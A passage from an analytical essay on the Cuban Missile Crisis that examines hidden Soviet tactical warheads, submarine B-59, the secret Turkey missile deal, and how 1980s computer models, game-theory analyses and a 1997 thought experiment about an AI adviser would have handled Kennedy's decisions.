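They had a reason for the difference. A medium-range missile is almost useless without a nuclear warhead, so finding one strongly suggests that a warhead is nearby. A Luna can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so finding one is much weaker evidence. In the CIA's formula, the likelihood ratio was high for the missile and low for the Luna. But a low ratio leaves an analyst close to the prior odds, which should not have been small for tactical warheads. According to Blanton, both superpowers routinely included such weapons in their war plans. An adviser that knew how the US Army equipped its forces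 could have guessed that the Soviet army did much the same.

One senior official, McCone, did raise the possibility on 26 October, when he showed Kennedy a photograph of a Luna launcher and mentioned "tactical nuclear weapons for fighting troops in the field". Government reviewers cut those 38 seconds of the briefing from the released tape, although the Kennedy Library's notes on the meeting include the remark. Anyone using the tape to reconstruct what Kennedy had been told would wrongly conclude that nobody had warned him.

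Morgan calls the tactical warheads a "known unknown", a gap in knowledge that a careful planner would have noticed and allowed for. He thinks the Joint Chiefs failed to do so because they badly wanted to invade. On 27 October, the day after McCone's remark, they recommended air strikes and an invasion.

The subject came up again only after the worst of the crisis had passed. On 29 October the Defense Intelligence Agency listed a Luna among the Soviet weapons but did not discuss whether it had a nuclear warhead. Kennedy then asked how modern Soviet equipment in Cuba affected the invasion plans. Taylor's reply of 2 November appears in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He called the plans "adequate and feasible" and expected about 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if neither side used nuclear weapons. He wrote that there was "no experience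 factor" for estimating losses in a nuclear battle. He added that they might be very heavy at first and that American nuclear retaliation would be devastating.

Historians don't know whether Taylor had new intelligence by then. He may just have been answering a question nobody had asked him on 27 October. An adviser without access to Soviet secrets could have asked it as soon as analysts identified the Luna.

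The FKRs accounted for 80 of the 98 warheads. American analysts had seen missiles of this kind but misidentified them, and an adviser working from their reports would have repeated the mistake. It also could not have known about the unsigned order or the ban of 27 October. It could reasonably have suspected that Cuba held a few nuclear rockets, but not dozens of nuclear cruise missiles.

### How one unknown number can decide the advice

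A simple calculation shows why even a vague suspicion should have mattered. The costs here are invented for illustration. Suppose that an invasion costs 1 unit if nobody uses nuclear weapons, that tactical nuclear use adds 1,000, and that leaving the missiles in Cuba costs 20. If *p* is the chance that an invasion leads to nuclear use, then

expected cost of invading = 1 + 1,000*p*

Invading is the better choice only if 1 + 1,000*p* is less than 20, so *p* must be below 1.9 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance of nuclear use, invading has an expected loss of 11, compared with 20 for leaving the missiles. At 5 per cent, the expected loss from invading rises to 51. Two advisers who agreed on the size of every loss could still give Kennedy opposite advice if one put the chance of nuclear use at 1 per cent and the other at 5.

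In October 1962 the chance of nuclear use depended on whether Cuba held tactical warheads and whether Soviet troops would fire them at an invader. An adviser that put the first at 10 per cent and the second at 25 per cent would have multiplied them to get 2.5 per cent and advised against invading, even though it thought Cuba probably had no tactical warheads. If it had put the chance of warheads at 5 per cent, the result would have been 1.25 per cent and it would have advised invading.

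Gribkov's disclosure raised the first of these figures to 100 per cent. Given the losses assumed here, invading is now the better choice only if the chance that Soviet troops would have fired was below 1.9 per cent. Somebody who trusts the ban of 27 October might put that chance at 10 per cent. The expected loss from invading would then be 101, about five times that from leaving the missiles.

The answer also depends on the invented costs. The general rule is

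highest acceptable chance = (cost of leaving the missiles − cost of invading) ÷ added cost of nuclear use

As a rough scale, if 1 unit stands for Taylor's estimate of 18,500 casualties, then 1,000 units stand for 18.5 million. A nuclear exchange confined to Cuba might cause far fewer casualties, and at 50 units the highest acceptable chance rises to 38 per cent. A general nuclear war would cause far more. Glaeser reports that American planners expected hundreds of millions of deaths in the socialist countries and tens of millions in the United States. If each death counts as one casualty, 300 million deaths would come to about 16,000 units, and the highest acceptable chance would fall to about 0.12 per cent.

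An adviser would therefore also have to judge whether a nuclear battle in Cuba would spread. Morgan thinks a full exchange between the superpowers was less likely than a local one, but possible. Blanton repeats a story from Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, about a similar chain of reasoning. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, wanted an immediate air strike on the missiles. Asked what the Soviets would do, he replied that they would knock out the American missiles in Turkey, and that the United States would then have to knock out a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would happen next, he said he hoped cooler heads would prevail.

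Kennedy also had more than two options. If he could get the missiles removed by trading away the American ones in Turkey, at a loss of 5 units, invading would be better only if the chance of nuclear use was below 0.4 per cent. Leaving out the trade makes the invasion look more reasonable than it was.

Bombing the long-range missiles without invading carried a separate risk. General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike, told Kennedy on 21 October that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles. The Soviet missile division later reported that it had been able to fire from all 24 launchers on 27 October. If Sweeney's percentages applied to the launchers, one or two would have survived, each able to send a one-megaton warhead at an American city. McNamara had argued on 16 October against attacking missiles that could already fire. His argument applied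 by the 27th, though nobody in Washington could be certain that the missiles were ready.

### After 28 October

The tactical weapons also change the advice for November. Khrushchev had promised to remove "the weapons you call offensive", and Kennedy's advisers did not know about the tactical warheads. Moscow at first planned to keep them in Cuba. On 8 November Soviet deputy premier Anastas Mikoyan, who was negotiating with Castro in Havana, proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining weapons. Moscow approved the next day.

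Mikoyan changed his mind as he got to know his hosts. Castro ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft, and he told Cuba's representative at the United Nations that the country had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had apparently made up, prohibited transferring nuclear weapons to other countries. The last warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

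An adviser that checked only whether the Soviets were removing the weapons they had promised to remove would have called the settlement a success while Cuba was close to becoming a nuclear power. American negotiators pressed for the removal of the Il-28 bombers, and Castro was furious when Khrushchev gave in. The quarrel that followed helped persuade Mikoyan that Cuba should not have the warheads, so American pressure over the bombers helped remove weapons that the Americans did not know existed.

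### Submarine B-59

The quarantine carried a nuclear risk of its own, although it seemed the cautious alternative to an attack. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left their Arctic base on 1 October, and their crews expected to be posted permanently to Cuba. Each submarine had one nuclear torpedo and 21 ordinary ones. The US Navy found and followed the submarines without knowing about the nuclear torpedoes (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

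McNamara worried that a Soviet captain might mistake an order to surface for an attack, so the Navy drew up a signalling procedure. American ships would drop practice depth charges, roughly as powerful as hand grenades, and send a sonar signal that meant "rise to surface". The submarine was then supposed to surface and sail east. Washington sent the procedure to Moscow, but Morgan finds no evidence that it reached any of the four captains. According to Glaeser, the captains were almost impossible to contact while submerged and had strict orders not to let anyone force them to the surface.

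The charges were also louder than officials in Washington thought. John Peterson, who had served on one of the destroyers, said at a conference in Havana in 2002 that sailors put the grenades inside cardboard toilet-paper tubes. The tube held the trigger in place until the cardboard dissolved in the water, so the grenade exploded deep down, next to the submarine. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, told the same conference that the explosions felt like sitting in an oil drum while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The temperature inside the submarines had passed 120 degrees Fahrenheit (49 degrees Celsius), and men were fainting from the heat and bad air.

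B-59 surfaced on the evening of 27 October with its batteries exhausted. An American patrol plane fired warning shots beside it, and ships and aircraft lit it with searchlights. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently thought he was under attack, but accounts differ on what he did next.

In the best-known version, which comes largely from Orlov, Savitsky decided while still underwater that war had broken out and ordered his crew to arm the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, calmed him down. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that a launch would normally have needed only two officers' approval, but that Arkhipov also had a say because he was aboard. Popular retellings often treat his refusal as a formal veto.

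Arkhipov's only known public account is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, after Savitsky's death. The National Security Archive published it in English in 2022. Arkhipov placed the dangerous moment on the surface, when he and Savitsky were standing in the conning tower, the raised structure above the hull. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead and fired more than 300 shells, and their lights blinded the captain. Arkhipov said Savitsky "could have instinctively, without contemplation" ordered an emergency dive. Once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or beside it. Arkhipov did not say that Savitsky gave such an order, and he did not mention his own part. He used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline about the incident.

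Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded another of the four submarines, filled in the missing part in a 2012 interview. In his account, Savitsky shouted for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He then tried to go below, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow ladder. Arkhipov, still in the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

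Each of these accounts has weaknesses as evidence. Arkhipov was there, but he opened his talk by attacking the journalist who had broken the story, and he wanted to protect the navy's reputation. Orlov and Ketov were more open, but Orlov had not been in the conning tower and Ketov had not been on board. The records from 1962 do not settle the matter either. The submarine commanders drafted a report for their superiors that December and left out the incident on B-59. American deck logs confirm the chase, the practice charges and the surfacing, but the Americans could not hear what Savitsky said.

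Morgan concludes that B-59 was "not quite as close to firing" as historians once thought. The Archive, working from much the same evidence, still writes that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo. They differ partly over what "close" means. If Ketov is right, the crew never began to prepare the weapon, and accounts that put the submarine moments from a launch are exaggerated. But the order seems not to have been carried out only because one man was in the way and another stayed calm, and no planner could have counted on either.

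The procedure itself was the weak point for an adviser in October 1962. Without knowing about the torpedo, the adviser could have asked whether the captains had received the instructions and whether Moscow could have reached a submerged submarine in time. It could also have guessed that Soviet vessels might carry nuclear weapons, since American forces carried them. On the day B-59 surfaced, American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles flew over Alaska to protect a U-2 that had strayed into Soviet airspace.

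The risk of a nuclear launch grows with every encounter. According to Burr and Blanton, Soviet submarines had surfaced three times during the crisis by 31 October. If each surfacing carried a 1 per cent chance of a launch, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one launch was 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. Using the losses assumed earlier for an invasion, the expected loss is about 30 units, compared with 20 for leaving the missiles in Cuba.

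That would not have been a reason to abandon the quarantine. The Navy could stop cargo ships without forcing submarines to the surface, and it could follow submarines without dropping charges. The crew of the USS *Speed* followed B-36, another of the four submarines, this way while the quarantine was suspended. The hidden torpedo is an argument only against using charges to force submarines to the surface, and an adviser that scored "blockade" as a single option would have missed that distinction.

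### The promise about Turkey

On 27 October most of ExComm opposed trading away the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. After the meeting Kennedy kept a few advisers behind and told them his brother would privately promise Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the Jupiters would leave within four or five months.

According to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, nine American officials, including the president, knew about the Turkey deal. All nine belonged to ExComm, whose other four regular members, among them Vice President Lyndon Johnson, McCone and Taylor, did not know. An AI adviser that had attended every full meeting of ExComm could have missed the concession that helped to end the crisis.

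Kennedy began to hide the deal at once. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts from his tapes that on 28 October he told former president Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal", and told Harry Truman that he had rejected it. He also secretly arranged a magazine article attacking Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, who had advised him to make the trade. Portside (2022) carries the Archive's account of the letters that revealed the concealment. Two days after the settlement, Robert Kennedy returned to Dobrynin a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the promise. According to Dobrynin, Robert Kennedy said that such a document could ruin his political career if it came out.

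The secrecy lasted for decades. Rusk and McNamara told Congress in early 1963 that there had been no trade. The Air Force removed the Jupiters that April without knowing why, according to the National Security Archive. Sorensen edited a "very explicit" reference to the deal out of Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*. He admitted this in 1989, when Dobrynin challenged him at a conference in Moscow. Burr and Nuti date the full acknowledgement of the deal to that year. Dobrynin's cable about the meeting became public in 1994. The National Security Archive's *Dubious Secrets of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2014) showed that the Pentagon was still deleting references to the missiles in Turkey from documents it released.

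Attentive outsiders suspected a trade. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and found that "almost everyone" he spoke to in the Italian leadership believed there had been one. Italy had Jupiters too, and some of the Italians had noticed that the Americans wanted to start removing them by 1 April. Senator John Stennis was also convinced. An adviser that compared the dates might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had to discount sworn or official statements by two cabinet members.

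An adviser that trusted the official record would have concluded that Kennedy succeeded almost entirely through firmness. In that version, he set up a blockade, prepared to invade Cuba and refused to trade missiles, and Khrushchev backed down in return for a promise not to invade. Sherman Kent, who was not one of the nine, reasoned similarly in 1964 when he took Khrushchev's retreat as a partial vindication of the September estimate. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in the White House, called Kennedy's handling of the crisis "matchlessly calibrated". Blanton traces the influence of such supposed lessons through the gradual escalation in Vietnam to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

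The CIA's formula shows how much the missing fact could mislead an adviser. Suppose the adviser starts with even odds on two rules: that firmness alone makes an opponent back down, and that firmness works only with a real concession. If the official story is four times as likely under the first rule, the adviser now favours that rule by 4 to 1. In the true story, Khrushchev received both a threat and a concession before he gave way. That fits both rules about equally well, so the likelihood ratio drops to about 1 and the odds return to about even. The adviser reasoned soundly in both cases, but officials had falsified the first account.

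The true record also does not prove that the secret offer decided the outcome. Soviet notes show Khrushchev pulling back from confrontation almost as soon as Kennedy announced the quarantine, five days before the offer. Glaeser describes the trade and still writes that Khrushchev yielded to superior American force. We cannot know whether Khrushchev would have accepted on 28 October without the offer.

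The deal also affects estimates of how close the invasion was. Morgan believes that Kennedy meant to order air strikes and an invasion on 29 or 30 October if Khrushchev refused, and Glaeser thinks a refusal would more likely than not have led to an invasion. Blanton portrays Kennedy as looking for a way out. In 1987 Rusk revealed that he and Kennedy had prepared a fallback on the night of 27 October, in which the secretary-general of the United Nations would publicly propose the missile trade and Kennedy would accept it. One edition of the Kennedy tapes casts doubt on that story. If it is true, Khrushchev's refusal might have led to a public trade, and American troops might never have come within range of the tactical warheads.

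## Computer models of Kennedy's choices, 1982 to 1990

In *Counterfactuals and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982), the American political scientists Stuart Thorson and Donald Sylvan used a program called JFK/CBA to reproduce Kennedy's choices in October 1962, then changed its information about the Soviets. A program like this can be used to explore what Kennedy might have done if, for example, Khrushchev had been more stubborn.

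JFK/CBA was a production system, a program made of if–then rules. Such a program keeps a list of statements assumed to be true. When statements on the list match the "if" part of a rule, the program adds the "then" part to the list, which may trigger further rules. McNamara's advice of 16 October would make a simple rule, "if the missiles can fire, then rule out an air strike."

According to Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), the program's 63 rules represented Kennedy's beliefs about cause and effect in world affairs. A user typed in sentence-like reports, each giving a Soviet action or a new piece of advice. The program then updated its plausibility ratings for various beliefs and options, and searched for an option that would lead towards an acceptable situation. Thorson and Sylvan first used it to reproduce the early stages of the real crisis. In later runs they changed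 the conditions, including how far the Soviets would go to avoid risk and how the Soviets responded to American moves. Mallery does not report what the program chose in those later runs.

Such runs can show which assumptions a decision depends on. If assuming a slightly bolder Khrushchev changes the choice from a blockade to an air strike, a president should know that the choice depends on a guess about how bold he is. But the runs test the program's 63 rules, which may not be the ones Kennedy followed. Thorson and Sylvan knew what Kennedy had chosen and could adjust the rules until the program chose the same, so its success with the early stages is only weak evidence that the rules were his.

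The program also accepted the first adequate option it found. If a blockade and an air strike were both acceptable, it would pick whichever came first on the list. Mallery reports that one of the designers considered this a weakness. The rule may fairly describe how a president decides, since the talk on 16 October began with air strikes and Kennedy favoured one that morning. But it would be a serious fault in an adviser, because two officials could enter the same facts and get different advice if they listed the options in different orders.

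Rules written for one case may not work in another. Mallery also reviewed ROSTOW, a program that imitated White House aide Walt Rostow as the Kennedy administration decided in late 1961 to send more military advisers to Vietnam. Its designers wanted to keep general rules about how officials behave separate from the facts of the case, but the two became mixed. Mallery thought scholars could learn a good deal from such models, but advised against using AI in critical areas of national defence.

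Ten years after JFK/CBA, its designers, Sylvan and Thorson (1992), argued in *Ontologies, Problem Representation, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that a focus on options can hide what matters most in a decision. They turned to how officials described the problem, and modelled the debate over whether the missiles were "offensive". Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow in September against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, so once his advisers used that word, doing nothing was hard to defend. An adviser that starts from a ready-made list of options joins after officials have settled how to describe the problem.

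### Thirty-four moves and 576 games

A Soviet team, Sergeev, Akimov and colleagues (1990), worked backward from what the two governments did to what they must have wanted. Their study, in *Interdependence in a Crisis Situation*, used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses.

Sergeev and colleagues listed 34 American and Soviet actions between July 1962 and January 1963 and treated each as a choice between cooperation and conflict. Two choices on each side give four possible outcomes. A government can rank four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so the two governments' rankings give 24 × 24 = 576 different games. A program calculated how likely each game was to produce the actual sequence of moves if both sides acted rationally on their rankings.

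The team repeated the calculation for segments of the list, cut at important dates. Up to 22 October, more than 160 games were equally likely. By 7 January 1963 only one serious candidate remained:

| | Soviet Union cooperates | Soviet Union chooses conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **United States chooses conflict** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the American ranking of that outcome and the second is the Soviet ranking, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The game is called Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side would most like to stand firm while the other gives way, but the worst outcome for both is that neither gives way. A side that expects its opponent to stand firm should give way, since 2 is better than 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game often used to describe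 the arms race, standing firm is better whatever the other side does.

Kennedy could not have used this result, because he had to settle on the quarantine by 22 October, when more than a quarter of all possible games still fitted equally well. An honest adviser using the method would have told him that it could not yet identify which game he was in.

The method gave a clearer answer at the height of the crisis. With the list cut at 26 October, two similar games stood out, and the team took them to imply that the United States would escalate. Strangely, the Americans in both games rank mutual cooperation last, below even mutual conflict. Yet on 27 October Kennedy secretly offered to remove the missiles from Turkey, so either American preferences changed almost overnight or the program had picked the wrong games.

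A simplified version shows how much depends on the assumption of rationality. Suppose that each side makes its best reply to the other's last move. If the Americans cooperate when the Soviets choose conflict, they must prefer that outcome to conflict on both sides, which cuts their 24 possible rankings to 12. Their reply to Soviet cooperation cuts the 12 to 6. Later moves can't narrow the rankings further. The Soviets also have six possible rankings left, so 6 × 6 = 36 games would fit equally well however long the list of moves was. Narrowing these to one game requires a stronger assumption, for instance that governments think several moves ahead. Chicken needs such an assumption anyway, because two sides that only made their best reply would abandon mutual cooperation at once. Each could move from its second-best outcome (3) to its best (4) by choosing conflict.

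How events are coded also matters. On 27 October Soviet officers shot down a U-2 although Khrushchev had forbidden it. A coder who records this as a Soviet choice of conflict attributes to Khrushchev a preference he did not have. The quarantine is ambiguous too, because it was more hostile than doing nothing but more restrained than bombing.

### Other games that fit

Game theorists have fitted many other games to the same events. Zagare (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the main ones. Two of them, by Nigel Howard and Steven Brams, use the same four outcomes and the same two choices for each side. They differ only in how the governments rank the outcomes, again with the American ranking first:

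| United States | Soviet Union | Howard | Brams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Withdraws the missiles | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Blockade | Keeps the missiles | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Air strike | Withdraws the missiles | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Air strike | Keeps the missiles | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |

Howard models the crisis as a game of Chicken in which the blockade counts as cooperation. If Khrushchev keeps the missiles despite the blockade, Kennedy should continue it, because an air strike would lead to the worst outcome of all. Brams ranks the same strike as the best outcome for the United States, so in his game Kennedy should bomb. Both games fit what happened, because Khrushchev withdrew the missiles and Kennedy never had to make that choice. The Joint Chiefs' advice on 27 October was closer to Brams's ranking. Howard's game is the better guide to the danger, because there were Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba.

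Howard and Brams also needed different reasoning to derive the compromise that ended the crisis. In ordinary Chicken, a compromise is unstable because each side would gain by going back on it. Howard therefore let each side adopt a conditional policy. The Soviets would withdraw the missiles only if the Americans did not bomb, and the Americans would hold off only if the Soviets had adopted that policy. John Harsanyi, another game theorist, objected that the United States had another policy that never did worse and sometimes did better. He argued that a rational Kennedy would choose it and that Khrushchev, expecting this, would keep his missiles.

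Brams had the players look further ahead. If the Soviets went back on the withdrawal, the Americans would bomb, the Soviets would withdraw after all, and the Americans would return to the blockade. This would put both sides back where they started, so the Soviets had no reason to go back on the withdrawal.

In 1966, Thomas Schelling, the best-known theorist of nuclear bargaining, described the crisis as a contest in risk-taking that Kennedy won. The Turkey deal was still secret then, and the result looked more like an American victory than it was. Robert Powell later turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in which a crisis could end only in victory for one side or in disaster. Zagare considers the lack of a compromise outcome a serious flaw in the model.

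Adding options does not settle the question either. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel gave each side three options, some of which the Americans could combine, and got twelve possible outcomes. Their model correctly goes from the discovery of the missiles to a blockade and then to a Soviet withdrawal. But each side considers only one move and one reply, so the model stops with the blockade still in place, although the Americans actually lifted it.

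Harrison Wagner's model added uncertainty about what the other side wanted. In it, Khrushchev learned about Kennedy by refusing to stop work on the missile sites, and what he learned made a bargain possible. Zagare finds this plausible but objects that Wagner inferred the leaders' preferences from their actions and then used those preferences to explain the same actions. The same objection applies to the Soviet team's 576 games. To test an inferred preference ranking, researchers would have to use it to predict moves they had not used to infer it.

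Zagare prefers his own model, which starts from a general theory of how conflicts escalate. He argues that it explains why the Soviets sent the missiles, why the Americans chose a blockade and why neither side went to war, but leaves others to judge. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) later modelled the crisis as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time, with both sides practising brinkmanship.

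An adviser that relied on any one of these games would give Kennedy a precise recommendation without showing him that it depended on the choice of game. It would do better to run several games and report where the results differ. For example, Howard's game and Brams's would have led to opposite recommendations on whether to bomb if Khrushchev refused.

### Kennedy's speeches as a network

The Soviet team added a second model because a table of rankings cannot show how a leader understood the situation. This model used cognitive mapping, which turns a person's stated beliefs into a network of causes and effects. According to Mallery, researchers had usually needed to interview the decision-maker to draw such maps. The Soviet team instead used a Senate speech Kennedy gave in June 1960, his statements at news conferences in September and November 1962, and his televised address of 22 October.

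Sergeev and colleagues found that before the crisis, most of the factors in these maps were under American control. At the start of the crisis, there were two and a half uncontrolled factors for every controlled one. Kennedy had previously treated unrest in poor countries and the Soviet nuclear threat as separate dangers, but in Cuba they merged. The rapid conversion of Cuba into a strategic base and the "insincerity of the Soviet leadership", both outside American control, harmed several American goals at once.

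The team then turned the map of the 22 October address into a simulation. Each item in the network had a level of activity, which links from other items could raise or lower. The researchers switched chosen inputs on or off and followed the effects through the network. They compared a scenario in which the Soviets showed neither "sincerity" nor "restraint" with one in which they showed both. With both switched on, the measures Kennedy had announced achieved 98 per cent of American goals, and he had no need to escalate further. The combined weight of previously secondary measures rose from 0 to 38 per cent.

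The 98 per cent is a score within a network built from Kennedy's own speech, not a chance of success. Because the speech blamed the crisis largely on Soviet deception, a map of it will show honesty solving the problem. The simulation makes Kennedy's public argument explicit and checks that it is consistent, but it contains no evidence about how Soviet officers or ministers would have behaved.

The map drawn from Kennedy's address also does not show what he privately thought. He wrote the address to win over Americans, allies and Khrushchev, while the tapes record him weighing options he did not want to discuss in public. A map drawn from the tapes might look quite different.

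The two scenarios also change sincerity and restraint together, so comparing the scenarios cannot show which factor mattered. Neither scenario covers the combination in the real crisis, when Khrushchev showed restraint by pulling back early but deceived Kennedy by keeping the tactical warheads secret.

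## Three studies that imagine an AI adviser, and why they disagree

The computer models of the 1980s were crude, but they were working programs whose output anyone could compare with what happened. Three later studies are thought experiments about what a hypothetical AI would have said in a past crisis. They reach different conclusions about 1962: one that an AI would have improved Kennedy's decisions, another that it might have started a nuclear war, and the third that it could have helped him understand Khrushchev as long as humans kept control.

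### An adviser without human faults

The most detailed of the three is Berkoff's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (1997). Berkoff, a US Army major studying at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, set out to tell software engineers what policymakers would want from AI and to persuade governments and companies to pay for it.

Berkoff began with what he calls impediments, the habits and pressures that spoil decisions. He looked for them in the leader, the group around the leader and the organisations that carry out orders, which in 1962 were Kennedy, ExComm and the US Navy. A leader may fit new facts to old beliefs or rely too much on the last crisis he remembers. A small group under stress may stop arguing, and a navy may follow its standing procedures when the president wants something else. After tracing these faults through the crisis, Berkoff added an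 imaginary AI and reasoned about how each decision would have changed. He did the same for the Middle East war of 1973.

Berkoff's AI is a team of cooperating programs, an idea he took largely from a 1995 report by the US Air Force's scientific advisory board. Some programs search for information, some watch events and raise alarms, and others simulate how Khrushchev, the Navy or ExComm itself would react to a proposal. The system learns from experience and keeps a record of why earlier officials chose as they did. It only advises, and Berkoff expects no more than an "80% solution" from it, with the rest left to human judgement.

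### What it would have told Kennedy

Kennedy began by deciding that the missiles must go. Berkoff considers this a hasty choice, made partly in anger at Khrushchev's lies, and argues that it cornered Khrushchev. The AI adviser Berkoff imagines would have simulated Kennedy's first reaction, explained why the Soviets might have sent the missiles and offered less confrontational options.

But Berkoff never describes an option that leaves the missiles in Cuba. His alternatives, such as sterner diplomacy and exposing the secret deployment to the world, are other ways of getting them out. He also has the AI look for weaknesses in Khrushchev that Kennedy could exploit to have the missiles removed. So the AI questions Kennedy's approach more than his goal. Berkoff also notes that Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow on 4 and 13 September against putting offensive weapons in Cuba. An adviser that wanted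 to keep Kennedy free to accept the missiles would have had to say so before those warnings, because by 16 October he could not accept them without going back on his word.

The AI is more useful on timing. ExComm heard on 16 October that the missiles would be fully operational in two weeks, but also that weapons of this type could be ready in six hours. It settled on two weeks without much debate, and Berkoff found that it kept that deadline even after learning that some missiles could already fire. A program that only rechecked the deadline whenever new intelligence arrived would have caught this.

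Berkoff's imagined AI would also have pressed ExComm on who controlled the warheads. McNamara said on 16 October that a local Soviet commander might launch a missile on his own initiative, and according to Berkoff nobody followed this up. The CIA had noticed that the storage bunkers were unfinished and took this as a sign that the warheads had not arrived. The AI would have considered that the warheads might be somewhere else, which they were.

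Berkoff's answer for the AI is weaker than his question. He suggests that it might have predicted that Moscow had left command of the missiles to officers in Cuba. He was relying on scholars of the 1980s who thought that crews could probably fire the missiles without orders from Moscow. If the National Security Archive is right that the long-range missiles needed codes from Moscow, the prediction would rest on a mistaken belief from the 1980s, which is still leakage because the AI could not have drawn on it in 1962.

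Berkoff thinks that news of the warheads' arrival might have shortened ExComm's deadline and "catapulted" the group towards an air strike. He adds that the AI might instead have led ExComm quickly to something less confrontational, and on the same page he has it argue against a strike because field commanders might launch. Warheads on the island favour striking at once because they reduce the time left before the missiles can fire, but they also make any missile that survives a strike far more dangerous. An adviser would have to put numbers on those two effects to say anything useful. Berkoff refers repeatedly to the AI's "probabilistic analysis" but gives no probabilities, whereas the CIA's replay of 1967 gave odds that readers could dispute.

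### The submarines

Berkoff's best finding concerns the submarines. He has the AI advise the Navy not to use explosive charges as signals, force submarines to the surface in front of American ships, or chase those that had already turned away from Cuba. It would probably also have told the Navy not to send out its patrol aircraft with live torpedoes.

Berkoff reached this advice without knowing how dangerous the charges were. In his history of the crisis, he wrote that "no significant encounter occurred" between the Navy and the submarines. Participants gave their accounts of B-59 and its nuclear torpedo in Havana in 2002, five years after he wrote, so his advice can't have come from them. He relied on facts that somebody in Washington could have gathered in October 1962. Nobody could confirm that the Soviet captains had received the signalling instructions, a captain would find it humiliating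 to surface beside American ships, and junior commanders had wide discretion to decide what counted as a hostile act.

Even so, Berkoff's own account could also support the opposite advice. When Kennedy learned that submarines were approaching, he told the Navy to make tracking them its highest priority and to do everything possible to protect its aircraft carriers. He later asked whether the first clash with the Soviets could be with something other than a submarine. McNamara replied that there was no alternative, because the danger to American ships was too great. An AI told to protect the carriers could have approved the charges and the live torpedoes. Berkoff's AI objects to them because he gave it Kennedy's other wish, to avoid an accidental clash.

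Berkoff blames the Navy's leaders for telling Kennedy and McNamara too little about what their ships were doing. His AI would have exposed the gap between the president's wishes and the Navy's procedures, but it would have needed those procedures and honest reports from the fleet, and the Navy controlled both. Berkoff expects that the admirals would have been more forthcoming if they had known an AI would scrutinise their reports, but they might also have left more out of them.

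### Accidents and the missiles in Turkey

The most worrying result, which Berkoff mentions almost in passing, is that the AI could have led Kennedy to "forgo the extensive safety mechanisms" he had set up against nuclear war. Kennedy distrusted his advisers after the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and the AI would have given him a more balanced view of the organisations he distrusted. Berkoff lists several precautions he took in 1962. Kennedy got information through more than one channel, chose a blockade to slow events down, opened a secret line to the Soviet ambassador and refused to bomb the anti-aircraft site that had shot down a U-2.

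Berkoff presents this as a benefit, but given what was hidden at the time, it would have been a serious loss. Bombing the anti-aircraft site would have killed Soviet soldiers on an island with dozens of tactical nuclear warheads, in response to a shot that Khrushchev had forbidden. Berkoff himself reports that Kennedy held back because, after reading a message from Khrushchev, he had a "gut instinct" that the shooting was not a deliberate escalation. Kennedy was right, yet Berkoff's chapter on AI treats gut reactions as faults for the machine to correct.

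Berkoff is also sure that the AI would have advised against the U-2 flight that entered Soviet airspace on 27 October. But the pilot had strayed off course, and nobody had proposed flying over the Soviet Union, so the AI would have had no such plan to reject. It could only have recommended grounding flights that might stray, which would have been sensible but would have meant stopping a great many Air Force missions.

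Berkoff imagines the AI giving two pieces of advice about the missiles in Turkey that are hard to combine. He first suggests that it might have helped Kennedy find a solution that didn't involve those missiles and spared him the loss of credibility. He then says that it would have recommended removing them earlier. Early removal would have taken away one Soviet grievance, but also the concession that Kennedy secretly offered on 27 October. Berkoff doesn't say which effect would have mattered more. By his account, Kennedy had ordered the missiles removed more than a year before the crisis and was angry to find them still there. If that is right, Kennedy had already decided to do what the AI would have recommended, but his government hadn't carried out the order.

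### How the description settles the result

Berkoff calls this a test of the hypothesis that AI improves decisions. At every step, he argues that Kennedy had a certain fault, that the AI corrects that fault, and that the AI would therefore have improved Kennedy's decision. The second claim comes from his own description of the AI, so no evidence from the crisis could contradict it. Before he discusses 1962, he has already written that the AI works impartially, acts as an "honest broker", challenges stereotypes, weakens groupthink and "exceeds human capabilities" in every task that good decision-making requires.

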